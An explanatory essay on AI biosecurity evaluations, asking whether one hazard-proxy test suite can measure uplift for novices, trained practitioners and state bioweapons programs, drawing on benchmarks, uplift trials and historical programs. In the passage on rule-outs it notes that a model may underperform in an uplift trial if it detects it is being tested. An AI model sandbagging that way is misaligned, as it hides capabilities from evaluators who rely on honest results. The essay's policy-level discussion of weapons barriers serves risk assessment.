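# Can one test of dangerous AI capability track risk from both novices and experts?

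## What a hazard proxy measures, and for which attacker

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. AI developers run these evaluations around the release of a new model, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Nobody may run the real experiment, so evaluators rely on hazard proxies, which are safe tests whose results stand in for the dangerous act. A proxy suite is a set of hazard proxies whose combined results inform one judgment of risk. Most published work of this kind concerns biology.

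How much a model would help depends on who is using it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. Beam answered 52% of 107 text questions about practical virology correctly, against 21.1% for human experts. On 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, it scored 61%, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist. Reflection AI also gave a pre-release version of Beam to ten people without a science education, and Kimi K3, a rival open model, to ten more. Each person had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, using only the assigned model as a source. A specialist marked the plans on 14 weighted points. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

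A model can beat virologists on a virology exam while most beginners who use it still produce plans that score zero. But the trial is thin evidence about beginners in general. One non-zero result in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. No group worked without AI, so nobody can calculate how much either model added. A plan that scored zero with AI cannot have gained anything on that scale, but the few plans that did score might have done so anyway. Beam also refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests on a separate test, so some of the zeros may reflect refusals rather than missing ability. A state laboratory, by contrast, employs people who can already do much of what the virology questions cover, and it may want help with entirely different tasks.

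### From a score to a judgment about an attacker

Between an exam score and a statement about a student or a state laboratory lies a chain of inference. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set it out link by link, adapting earlier work on quantitative risk modelling. Evaluators first write a threat model, an account of who attacks, whom they attack and by what means. They split the attack into steps, which in biology run from planning and acquisition through to delivery. For each step they look for a test of the relevant skill, give it to the model and record a score. Then they estimate how far a model with that score would raise a given attacker's chance of completing the step, and finally they combine the steps into a judgment of risk:

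Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and H the expected harm if it does. Test scores bear mainly on P, which for an attack of k steps is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given success at all the earlier ones. If a step can be completed by several routes, its p is one minus the chance that every route fails. An analyst who models only one route will therefore underestimate P.

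Anterola and colleagues let the values of p vary by actor tier, a class of possible attackers with the same level of skill and resources. They use four tiers: a novice with basic scientific schooling, a practitioner trained to about master's level, an expert team with doctorates and laboratory access, and a state program. The threat model therefore considers the attacker at the start and again near the end, when someone converts a test score into a probability. In between, the AI model takes the test alone, so its score doesn't depend on who will later use the model.

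That conversion is the weakest step. In cybersecurity, analysts can compare their estimates with breach reports and with attacks on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for such a check. Anterola and colleagues treat every p in biology as a structured expert guess and decline to derive a working threshold from these guesses.

A novice has at most basic technical schooling and little or no laboratory experience, but studies draw the line differently. Reflection AI recruited people with no science education, while the novice in Anterola and colleagues' scheme has some science education. An expert has advanced training and practice in the relevant field, which need not include any work on weapons. The virologists who scored 21.1% are experts in this sense, so outscoring them on virology questions does not show that a model can match a weapons program.

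An actor's bottleneck is the step at which they are most likely to fail. Help matters most there because, under the product formula, making a step certain multiplies P by 1/p, which is largest where p is smallest. In a hypothetical three-step attack, an attacker with chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 succeeds once in 40 attempts. Perfect help with the middle step would raise this to one in four, while perfect help with the first step would raise it only to one in 20. For another attacker, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, perfect help with the middle step would raise the chance of success only from about 16% to 18%. A test of the model on the middle step alone would give the same score in both cases.

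### Relative and absolute uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than with the other tools available, such as web search. Analysts express it as the ratio of the two success rates (relative uplift) or the difference between them (absolute uplift). Both measures are correct, but they can rank actors in opposite order. Suppose a detailed recipe increases a beginner's success rate with soufflés from 2% to 10% and a chef's from 80% to 95%. The beginner has the larger relative uplift, fivefold compared with about 1.2-fold for the chef, but the chef has the larger absolute uplift, 15 percentage points compared with 8.

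How much a recipe helps also depends on what it contains. Step-by-step basics help a beginner but add little for a chef, who might get more from one line about an unfamiliar ingredient. Using a recipe takes the kitchen equivalent of protocol literacy, the ability to read a written laboratory procedure, follow it and see what has gone wrong. No recipe fully conveys the feel of folding egg whites. Such skill, learned by doing, is called tacit knowledge, and biosecurity researchers disagree about how much of it a weapon requires.

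The ratio of aided to unaided success rates is a poor measure of how much a model helps people who already succeed often. Success rates stop at 100%, so someone who succeeds 60% of the time unaided can never show a doubling. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found a version of this problem in Anthropic's account of a planning trial with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold gain over a baseline of 25%. Reaching it would take a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale runs past 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range.

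Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm due to AI as a difference, by subtracting the harm expected without it, but the trigger they sketch for biology is a ratio, with a doubling as their example. Novices can trip such a trigger more easily than an expert team that starts with a high chance of success, even if the expert team gains more in absolute terms. A ratio trigger can also trip when AI adds very little risk. Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles P for any attacker, but an attacker whose P was one in a million still has only two chances in a million.

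### What the common proxies sample

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early public proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and consultants first wrote threat models, then drafted questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of hazardous knowledge. WMDP tests whether a model can identify the sort of fact an attacker might look up. It is also meant to evaluate methods for removing such knowledge from a model, which may be why Ho and Berg found many of its questions closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work.

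The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, tests practical troubleshooting. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the original test has 322 questions, some with images, on complex virology procedures. In the format that Reflection AI used, each question offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Ten statements allow more than a thousand combinations, so an expert score near 22% is far above guessing. Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative about real risk than WMDP because its questions draw on tacit knowledge relevant to making pathogens. They add that multiple-choice questions generally miss the part of that knowledge that is manual skill.

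ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology tasks, samples protocol literacy by having the model find an error inserted into a published laboratory procedure. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor, ProtocolQA2, with longer procedures. Specialists change a detail such as an incubation temperature so that the experiment would clearly fail, describe the failure, and ask the model to name the cause. Ho and Berg object that an attacker could look up the correct published version. This is a fair objection about planted errors, but it has less force for a beginner who has the correct version and has made their own mistake.

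All three tests date from an earlier generation of models. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that several models now match or exceed experts on WMDP's biology questions. The best open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score about 86% on those questions. The top model in Reflection AI's comparison of open models scored 56.4% on the text portion of VCT's 2026 edition. ProtocolQA2 remains harder, and the top systems in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) score around 0.6 out of 1 on it using software tools.

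Evaluators also have models write long plans or essay answers and grade them for accuracy and completeness. This tests whether a model can put all the steps in the right order. The best-known set of such questions, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, no longer distinguishes between strong models because they score near the top.

Agent tasks give the model software tools and a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three jobs: designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and a problem related to screening DNA orders. Every model beat the median of the human comparison group, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience who could also program. Liu and colleagues also checked one proxy in a real laboratory. In three runs with a harmless commercial kit, robot scripts from an OpenAI model assembled the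 DNA correctly after a human assistant passed error messages back to the model. The success rate was higher than in simulation, so in this case the proxy understated what the model could do.

In expert red teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help with a real attempt. The exercise covers only what those specialists think to try. A human uplift trial gives one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compares what the two groups achieve. It is the only one of these proxies that tests members of an actor tier along with the model, and its result applies primarily to that tier.

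The tests cover the route to harm unevenly. Anterola and colleagues matched biological tests to steps, placing the long-form questions at planning, and VCT and the protocol questions at the early and middle steps. They found no generally accepted test for the late steps. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their three jobs leave out parts of the route.

Good and bad results also carry different weight. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to assist misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together. Concluding from poor results that a model lacks a dangerous capability, known as a rule-out, assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Reflection AI counted refusals on VCT as wrong answers, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it detects that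 it is being tested. A rule-out also applies only to attackers who need the tested skill. A model that is weak at laboratory troubleshooting would be a poor tutor for a student but could still help an expert team with computational design.

The case against relying on a single suite is that bottlenecks differ between actor tiers, so a suite that yields one verdict will misstate the risk for at least one tier, either by overrating help that the tier does not need or by missing help that it does. Developers' policies already tend to separate the tiers, with a known-threat threshold for models that could help people with basic training make existing weapons and a novel-threat threshold for expert-level help toward new ones. But different bottlenecks alone would not prove a single suite misleading, because if a model's skills all improve together, a score on one could be a fair proxy for the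 others.

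## Where novices, practitioners and state programs get stuck

The case against a single test suite rests on the premise that attackers with different skills fail at different steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, separates six attributes of attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Analysts usually rank attackers on a single scale instead, from novice to state program, but an attacker can be strong in some attributes and weak in others. A graduate student may know the field well but have no private laboratory and no colleagues to ask, while a wealthy cult may have buildings, money and years to spend, but few people with the right skills. A shortage of any one of the six can stop an attacker, and an AI model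 can make up for only some of them.

### Novices

Many novices would get stuck before they reached a laboratory, because they cannot read the relevant research. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* calls the literature largely indecipherable to outsiders because of its jargon. Language models are well suited to removing this obstacle, since they can restate specialist material in plain words and answer follow-up questions. But novices often do not know what to ask, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the people whose specific problems models can solve are those who know what to ask for. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do. They can ask more precise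 questions and judge the answers.

A novice who understands a procedure may still lack the skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) names the skill of executing complex protocols as one of the main barriers for novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that AI does little to lower this barrier. In her view, written instructions from an AI model do not give the user practical skill, and they sometimes contain critical errors that a non-expert would not notice. Novices also have few chances to practise. According to AI Frontiers, legitimate researchers who want to work with the more dangerous pathogens need an approved facility,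 security clearance and specialized training before they can begin to acquire the tacit skills.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) identified three technical barriers for attackers who act alone or in very small groups. They must find a suitable agent, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan the operation. For the second barrier, his informed guesses are that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could synthesize a virus in a laboratory without advanced AI help, compared with 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.1% of others. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed his model and reached similar central estimates overall, with wide uncertainty.

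If the guesses are roughly right, a laboratory biologist is about 200 times as likely to have the skill as someone with no technical degree. But four in five of those biologists would also fail, so laboratory skill must be a bottleneck even for people well above the novice tier.

### Trained practitioners and expert teams

Scientific training is narrow, and trained people find troubleshooting hard even within their own specialties. Chan and colleagues note that the virologists who averaged only about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test were answering questions in their own areas of expertise. In another test, BioLP-Bench, test-takers must find the one critical mistake in a laboratory procedure. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the human baseline as 38.4%, from people with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and laboratory experience.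 The expert baseline on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA is much higher, at 79%, so the format matters a good deal. An exam may also understate practitioners' ability, because at the bench they can repeat an experiment and watch what changes.

Practitioners have more to learn outside their own specialties. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that skill with one biological agent transfers poorly to another, even within the same family, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to a second almost has to start over. The steps of an attack also require different skills. Someone who can grow a small sample may know nothing about producing, stabilizing or testing a large quantity.

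A practitioner would need different help from AI than a novice would. Chan and colleagues expect experts from adjacent fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the relevant field to gain mostly speed, breadth and troubleshooting support. The knowledge a practitioner lacks may be elementary to a colleague in another field. Someone working in secret cannot ask that colleague, so a model that answers elementary questions in many fields could be more useful to them than one that answers the hardest questions in a single field.

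Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had people with graduate training and still failed at biological weapons. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls its biological program the most extensive non-state program uncovered so far, and concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses the cult's impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and infers that a mass-casualty biological attack is considerably harder to carry out than many people had alleged.

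*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account and draws on key insiders. These included cult members interviewed on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said the cult's biological and chemical programs differed because growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe.

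Aum produced a working chemical weapon but no working biological one under the same leadership and with the same pool of money, so a general lack of funds or motivation cannot explain the difference. A lack of bench skill can, but so can other factors, since different people ran the two efforts and may have managed them differently. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) describes both Aum and South Africa's state program as cases where the organization and management of the work held back people who had relevant knowledge. The evidence doesn't show whether poor bench skill or bad management caused Aum's biological effort to fail.

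The anthrax letters mailed to news organizations and members of the US Congress in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a veteran researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, but the suspect died before trial and no court tested that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the sender had years of practice with the agent and lawful access to an equipped laboratory, so he had already passed the steps at which Aum failed. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate risk because they can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring, so safeguards built into an AI model do less to stop them.

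Bleek counts the letters and Aum's program as the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread a biological weapon of this type. Aum's program was well funded but run by outsiders, and it failed. The letters were a small but lethal attack, carried out by one insider according to the FBI. A model that could troubleshoot might conceivably have helped Aum, but it's hard to see how it would have helped the insider.

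### State programs

The history of the two largest state bioweapons programs suggests that hiring virologists removes only some of the obstacles that stop a student or a cult. In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a virology institute that the Soviet Union founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading civilian scientists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though specialists from an older weapons facility trained them. The American program recruited from the country's best universities but had no such teachers. Its former scientists told her that it took about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. She compares this with research on nuclear weapons, which found that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

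Moving production to a new site caused another delay. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts how Soviet planners assigned a plant in Kazakhstan to make a weapon designed at a Russian institute. The plant received extensive written procedures and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to local equipment, staff and conditions then took three more years of experiments. The plant took five years in all to achieve production, and its weapon differed from the original design.

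This is probably the clearest historical case of full instructions failing to transfer a skill, because the recipients were professionals, the instructions came from people who had already succeeded, and nobody was short of money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it to argue against treating tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that a better manual could include. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: what one person has learned through years of practice; what a team knows collectively, which no member fully possesses and which tends to be lost when the team breaks up; and what is embedded in an organization's working habits. Language models can help with the first kind at best, and only with the part that people can put into words.

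The later steps are also difficult, because a biological agent has to survive processing, large-scale production, storage and testing before anyone can deliver it as a weapon. Each stage needs different skills, and each can ruin the work of the stage before. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, both the American and Soviet programs at times met contamination they could not overcome, as well as agents that failed partway through. Her book *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) titles its chapter on the American program "scientific progress, operational failure" and its chapter on the Soviet program "failed integration". She told Hear This Idea that only these two states had succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that their success was limited.

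Secrecy makes these problems worse. A covert program has to restrict who may talk to whom, which, she argues in her 2012 article, slows the spread of knowledge the work depends on. Inspections, or the prospect of them, have led programs to halt work, move equipment and possibly destroy documents and stocks. An AI adviser that was available at any hour and needed no security clearance might relieve part of this problem, but it could not show a technician the original team's manual techniques.

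Writers on AI often name a different bottleneck for states, the design of new agents. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that AI might help even the Russian state build worse things than the world has yet seen. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects lower barriers for inexperienced actors in the near term and regards AI-assisted pathogen design as the most consequential threat in the long term. Transformer says such design needs specialized biological software rather than a general chatbot, although the distinction between the two is becoming less clear.

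The two views are compatible because they concern different aims. A state that wants to reproduce what the Soviet Union had would struggle mostly with production and organization. A state that wants something new has to design it first, and then faces the same problems with a less familiar agent. Computational help with design would therefore raise the worst outcome a capable program could reach, but it would not solve the production and organizational problems that hold back less capable programs.

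Some states may also choose not to pursue biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Cross and Carus (2025) likewise weigh technology against military utility and bureaucratic factors in asking what leads countries to adopt such weapons. If limited usefulness holds states back, an AI that scores higher on a laboratory test would do little to change their behavior unless it also made the weapons easier to control.

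### Which AI capability would help which attacker

In 2024 Rose and colleagues, also of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published a table of expert judgments on how much particular AI capabilities would help particular attackers. Shanghai AI Lab used two of its rows to decide what to test, one on expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning and the other on troubleshooting practical laboratory work.

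| Attacker | People and facilities | Expert-level knowledge | Laboratory troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable group | Hundreds of researchers, with doctoral-level skill and sophisticated but not state-of-the-art facilities | Considerable uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Somewhat capable group | Tens of researchers with narrow doctoral expertise, perhaps a university-type laboratory | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
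| Highly skilled individual | One person with post-doctoral expertise in specific areas and limited access to facilities | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Novice | Less than undergraduate biology, basic equipment at home | Not among those expected to gain considerably | Significant uplift |

The experts did not expect novices to gain considerably from a knowledgeable model, even though novices have the least knowledge. One explanation is that expert-level reasoning about experiments is useful only to someone who can run them. Help with troubleshooting is closer to what a beginner at the bench needs, while a group of several hundred researchers already employs people who can diagnose one another's failures.

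The two rows partly support both sides of the dispute over a single suite. The experts rated troubleshooting a significant help to three of the four tiers, so a good troubleshooting test would be relevant to all three. But a suite with only that test would be least informative about the best-equipped attackers, and a suite of expert-level knowledge questions would be least informative about novices.

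These ratings are hypotheses that predate most of the human trials. The table's top tier is also modest by Cold War standards, so even a complete version would not cover a program on the Soviet scale. Shanghai AI Lab left out autonomous biological research, linking language models to biological tools, and general-purpose biological foundation models because no standard benchmarks existed for them. It warned that these capabilities could bring qualitatively different levels of uplift. They are also the closest to designing new agents, where a well-staffed program might have the most to gain. Test suites that follow the available benchmarks will therefore tend to cover the top tier less well.

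The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was more cautious than the table. It said that AI advice could help both experts and novices, but that experts still disagreed about whether the systems of the time would substantially help realistic attackers.

### How far the tiers overlap

The tiers are crude, because an expert is always an expert in something. A virologist may be a novice at industrial production, and the leading scientists at the Soviet virology institute spent about five years learning weapons work. An evaluator who writes "expert team" in a threat model therefore has to say which steps the team has done before. The tiers still differ, because a trained scientist who enters a new area can already read the literature, run controls and recognize a failed experiment, and can expect to learn faster than someone without these habits.

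Groups complicate matters further because they pool skills. Suppose that an attack has two steps, and that one specialist has a 90% chance at the first and 10% at the second, while another has the reverse. Alone, each succeeds 9% of the time. If each does the step they know, the pair succeeds 81% of the time without an AI model. Chan and colleagues similarly write that organized groups can turn gains in information into operational capacity, whereas lone actors remain limited by expertise and physical execution. A model that stands in for a missing specialist is therefore potentially most valuable to someone with no colleagues, provided that a person can learn the missing skill from text. The example also assumes that the first specialist can hand over the work without loss, but a handover can go badly wrong, as it did at the Kazakh plant.

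The student, the cult and the Soviet plant each lacked a different tacit skill, so the fact that tacit skill limited all three doesn't show that they share one bottleneck or that one test would do. A beginner lacks basic technique, which a patient adviser might partly teach. The plant lacked knowledge that belonged to another team at another site. A model's score on common laboratory problems is some evidence of whether it could teach basic technique, but very little evidence of whether it could supply what the plant was missing.

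Researchers also disagree about how much of this skill cannot be learned from text. The Belfer Center says that language models and open biological tools can help users substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that calls the tacit-knowledge barriers overstated. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases cannot settle the question, because no one in them had an adviser who could respond to each failure as it happened. Trials with human participants are more likely to settle it, at least for beginners.

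The historical record is thin, with only a few non-state efforts, two large state programs and a handful of smaller ones, all of them older than modern AI. Much of the evidence on the state programs comes from one researcher's interviews with people recalling secret work decades later. Analysts may also learn more from past failures about mass-casualty weapons than about harm in general, because CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that novices and experts alike can cause some biological harm without AI.

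Expert opinion can't easily replace a longer record. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make the kind of weapon he knew, and he said it would be easy. She then had him talk through every stage. At each one he thought of another skill, piece of equipment or colleague the terrorists would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists did the same. People who know one step well seem to underestimate the difficulty of the others until they have to go through the whole sequence, which is a reason to treat quick ratings of "significant" or "moderate" uplift with care.

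The premise still holds in a weaker form despite these objections. Novices, practitioners and state programs share some bottlenecks, but the order and importance of those bottlenecks differ. All three struggle with troubleshooting. Novices run into it as soon as they finish reading, practitioners mostly at the edge of their specialty, and state programs each time they move work to a new team or plant, when they can assign dozens of people to the problem for years. A model much better at troubleshooting would help all three somewhat, but it would decide the outcome only for an attacker who could already complete the other steps. A lone practitioner with a laboratory is more likely to be in that position than a beginner at home.

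## When one score can serve for two kinds of attacker

Whether one score can serve attackers who get stuck at different steps depends on how closely models' abilities at those steps rise together.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a novice who wants to copy an existing weapon has to acquire the knowledge (a 0.1 chance of success) and do the bench work (0.05). An expert team that wants to make a new weapon is much more likely to succeed at those two steps (0.95 and 0.8), but it also has to design the agent (0.02) and scale up production (0.2). Multiplying these invented chances gives the novice a 0.005 chance of success overall, or one in 200, and the expert team about 0.003, or one in 330.

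Suppose an evaluator tests two AI models on two steps, knowledge and design. Each score equals the chance that someone relying on the model would pass that step, and attackers use a model only for steps where it does better than they would alone.

| | Knowledge score | Design score | Average score | Novice's chance | Expert team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 0.005 | 0.003 |
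| Model X | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| Model Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Model X makes the novice nine times as likely to succeed but doesn't help the expert team, which is already better than X at the knowledge step. Model Y makes the expert team ten times as likely to succeed but doesn't help the novice, whose attack has no design step. Yet X's average score is three times as high as Y's. An evaluator with a single cut-off at 0.3 would hold back X and clear Y, even though only Y helps the experts.

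Adjusting the average does not solve the problem. A lower cut-off of 0.15 would flag both models, but it would also flag a model that scored 0.28 on knowledge and 0.02 on design, which would not help the experts at all and would help the novice less than a third as much as X does. If the evaluator gave design more weight, it would need about 82% of the total before Y outranked X. At 90%, X would score only 0.11 and could be missed. Separate cut-offs for knowledge and design flag both models without any weighting, although how much each gain matters depends on how many attackers are in each tier.

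The formula also shows that some kinds of help can achieve little. Perfect help with design would multiply the expert team's overall chance of success by 50, and perfect help with scale-up would multiply it by five, but the figure is only 1.25 for bench work and about 1.05 for knowledge. Since even a flawless tutor would raise that chance by only about 5%, a test of tutoring is nearly irrelevant to this team, however well the evaluator designs it.

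### How retries, hired help and related skills change the result

The example assumes that each attacker gets one try at each step and hires no outside help, and that skill at one step is unrelated to skill at another. Real attackers can violate all three assumptions.

With n independent tries at a step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries would raise the novice's chance at the bench from 0.05 to 0.40 and the expert team's chance at design from 0.02 to 0.18. Help from AI then multiplies the chance of success at the repeated step by less, because retries have already raised it. Model Y would make the expert team about five times as likely to succeed, rather than ten times. Retries therefore shift the bottleneck toward steps that an attacker can't repeat.

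The formula for retries also applies only if the attacker recognizes a failure and tries something different. A novice who makes the same mistake ten times without noticing has effectively tried once. A model that helped a novice see what went wrong could therefore be more useful than one that slightly improved each attempt, while a well-staffed program could use its retries without such help.

An attacker who hires someone for a step replaces their own chance of success at that step with the hired person's. If the novice could hire a technician with a 0.8 chance at the bench, Model X would raise the overall chance from 0.08 to 0.72. That is still a ninefold gain, but it adds 64 percentage points, compared with four for the novice working alone. Models may also make hiring easier, which a test of laboratory skill would not measure. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink,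 2023) cites an exercise in which students without scientific training used language models for an hour and learned, among other things, that they might contract out laboratory work. The exercise had no comparison group using ordinary web search, so it doesn't show how much the models added.

Overlap between the two skills can change the result most. Imagine 100 would-be attackers, of whom ten have the knowledge and five have the bench skill. If the skills are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is one half. If all five people with the bench skill also have the knowledge, it is five. Teaching the knowledge to everyone else would then add no capable attackers, because nobody else can do the bench work, and Model X's ninefold gain would disappear.

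Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem because their p for each step already assumes success at the earlier ones. But the later p values may fall when someone relies on AI for an earlier step. Someone who can plan an experiment from their own knowledge is probably better at lab work than someone who needed a chatbot to plan it. An analyst who raises the first p and leaves the others unchanged will overstate how much AI helps novices, whose skills at the later steps are the most doubtful.

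### Two conditions for relying on one suite

A single test suite would be enough if all the relevant abilities rose together. Models could then be ranked on one scale, with the known-threat threshold below the novel-threat threshold. Any good test could place a model on that scale, so evaluators could judge how much it helps with design without testing design directly. A positive correlation between abilities is not sufficient for this, because two abilities can correlate strongly across 100 models and still diverge in the one a developer is about to release.

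One suite could also serve for rule-outs if the tiers were nested, so that every model able to help an expert team could also pass the novice's tests. A model that failed those tests would then be safe with respect to both kinds of attacker, but a model that passed them might or might not help experts. The abilities could still improve at different speeds, as long as models could pass the novice's tests by the time they could help experts. A single model that could help experts but failed the novice's tests, like the invented Model Y, would break the rule.

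Nesting is also of little use for the strongest models, because they rarely fail. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it was then testing outperformed human experts on written questions about troubleshooting experiments. Evaluators therefore had no poor results on these questions that they could use to rule out help to experts.

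### Whether models' abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that one such sum accounted for about 71% of the variance in the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, whose subjects included mathematics, medicine and commonsense reasoning.

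Work on newer models gives similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79%. The research organization Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the index's underlying data for benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half the variance.

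Ren and colleagues also included WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model's general score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy on the biology questions, 0.81 on chemistry and 0.86 on cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the correlation of about 0.82 between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The WMDP correlations are the most direct support for using one scale, because they link general ability to a test of dangerous knowledge. But several of the general benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, and the correlations are weak evidence about skills such as diagnosing a failed experiment or designing a protein.

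A strong common factor still leaves room for large errors about individual models. If the factor explains 75% of the variance on a test, the typical error in predicting a model's score from the factor alone is half the standard deviation of the scores, because the square root of the unexplained 0.25 is one half. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction would typically be about ten points off. If the factor explains only half the variance, which is Epoch AI's figure, it would be about 14 points off. Errors of that size don't matter much for a model far below a threshold, but they can reverse the verdict on a model close to one.

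The models in these comparisons also vary widely in age and size. On a separate page, Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small gap is evidence of a common factor. However, Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, while models released close together may not. The correlations are therefore least informative about how a model differs from its recent rivals, which is usually what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to release it.

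Exceptions have already appeared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between every pair of six major benchmarks, but the correlation between a test of code generation and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so that figure is uncertain. Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance in its own data. Models that scored high on it were good at using software but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

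Epoch AI uses this pattern to contrast two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on software agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

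The difference matters for hazard proxies. In a deep world, a developer could hardly produce a model that was excellent at biological design but ignorant of biology. In a contingent world, a single scale works only while developers keep improving all capabilities together, and training a model heavily on biological data could improve its design ability with little effect on its general score. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a statistical method for giving each model a single number, acknowledges that capabilities probably depend on a range of skills.

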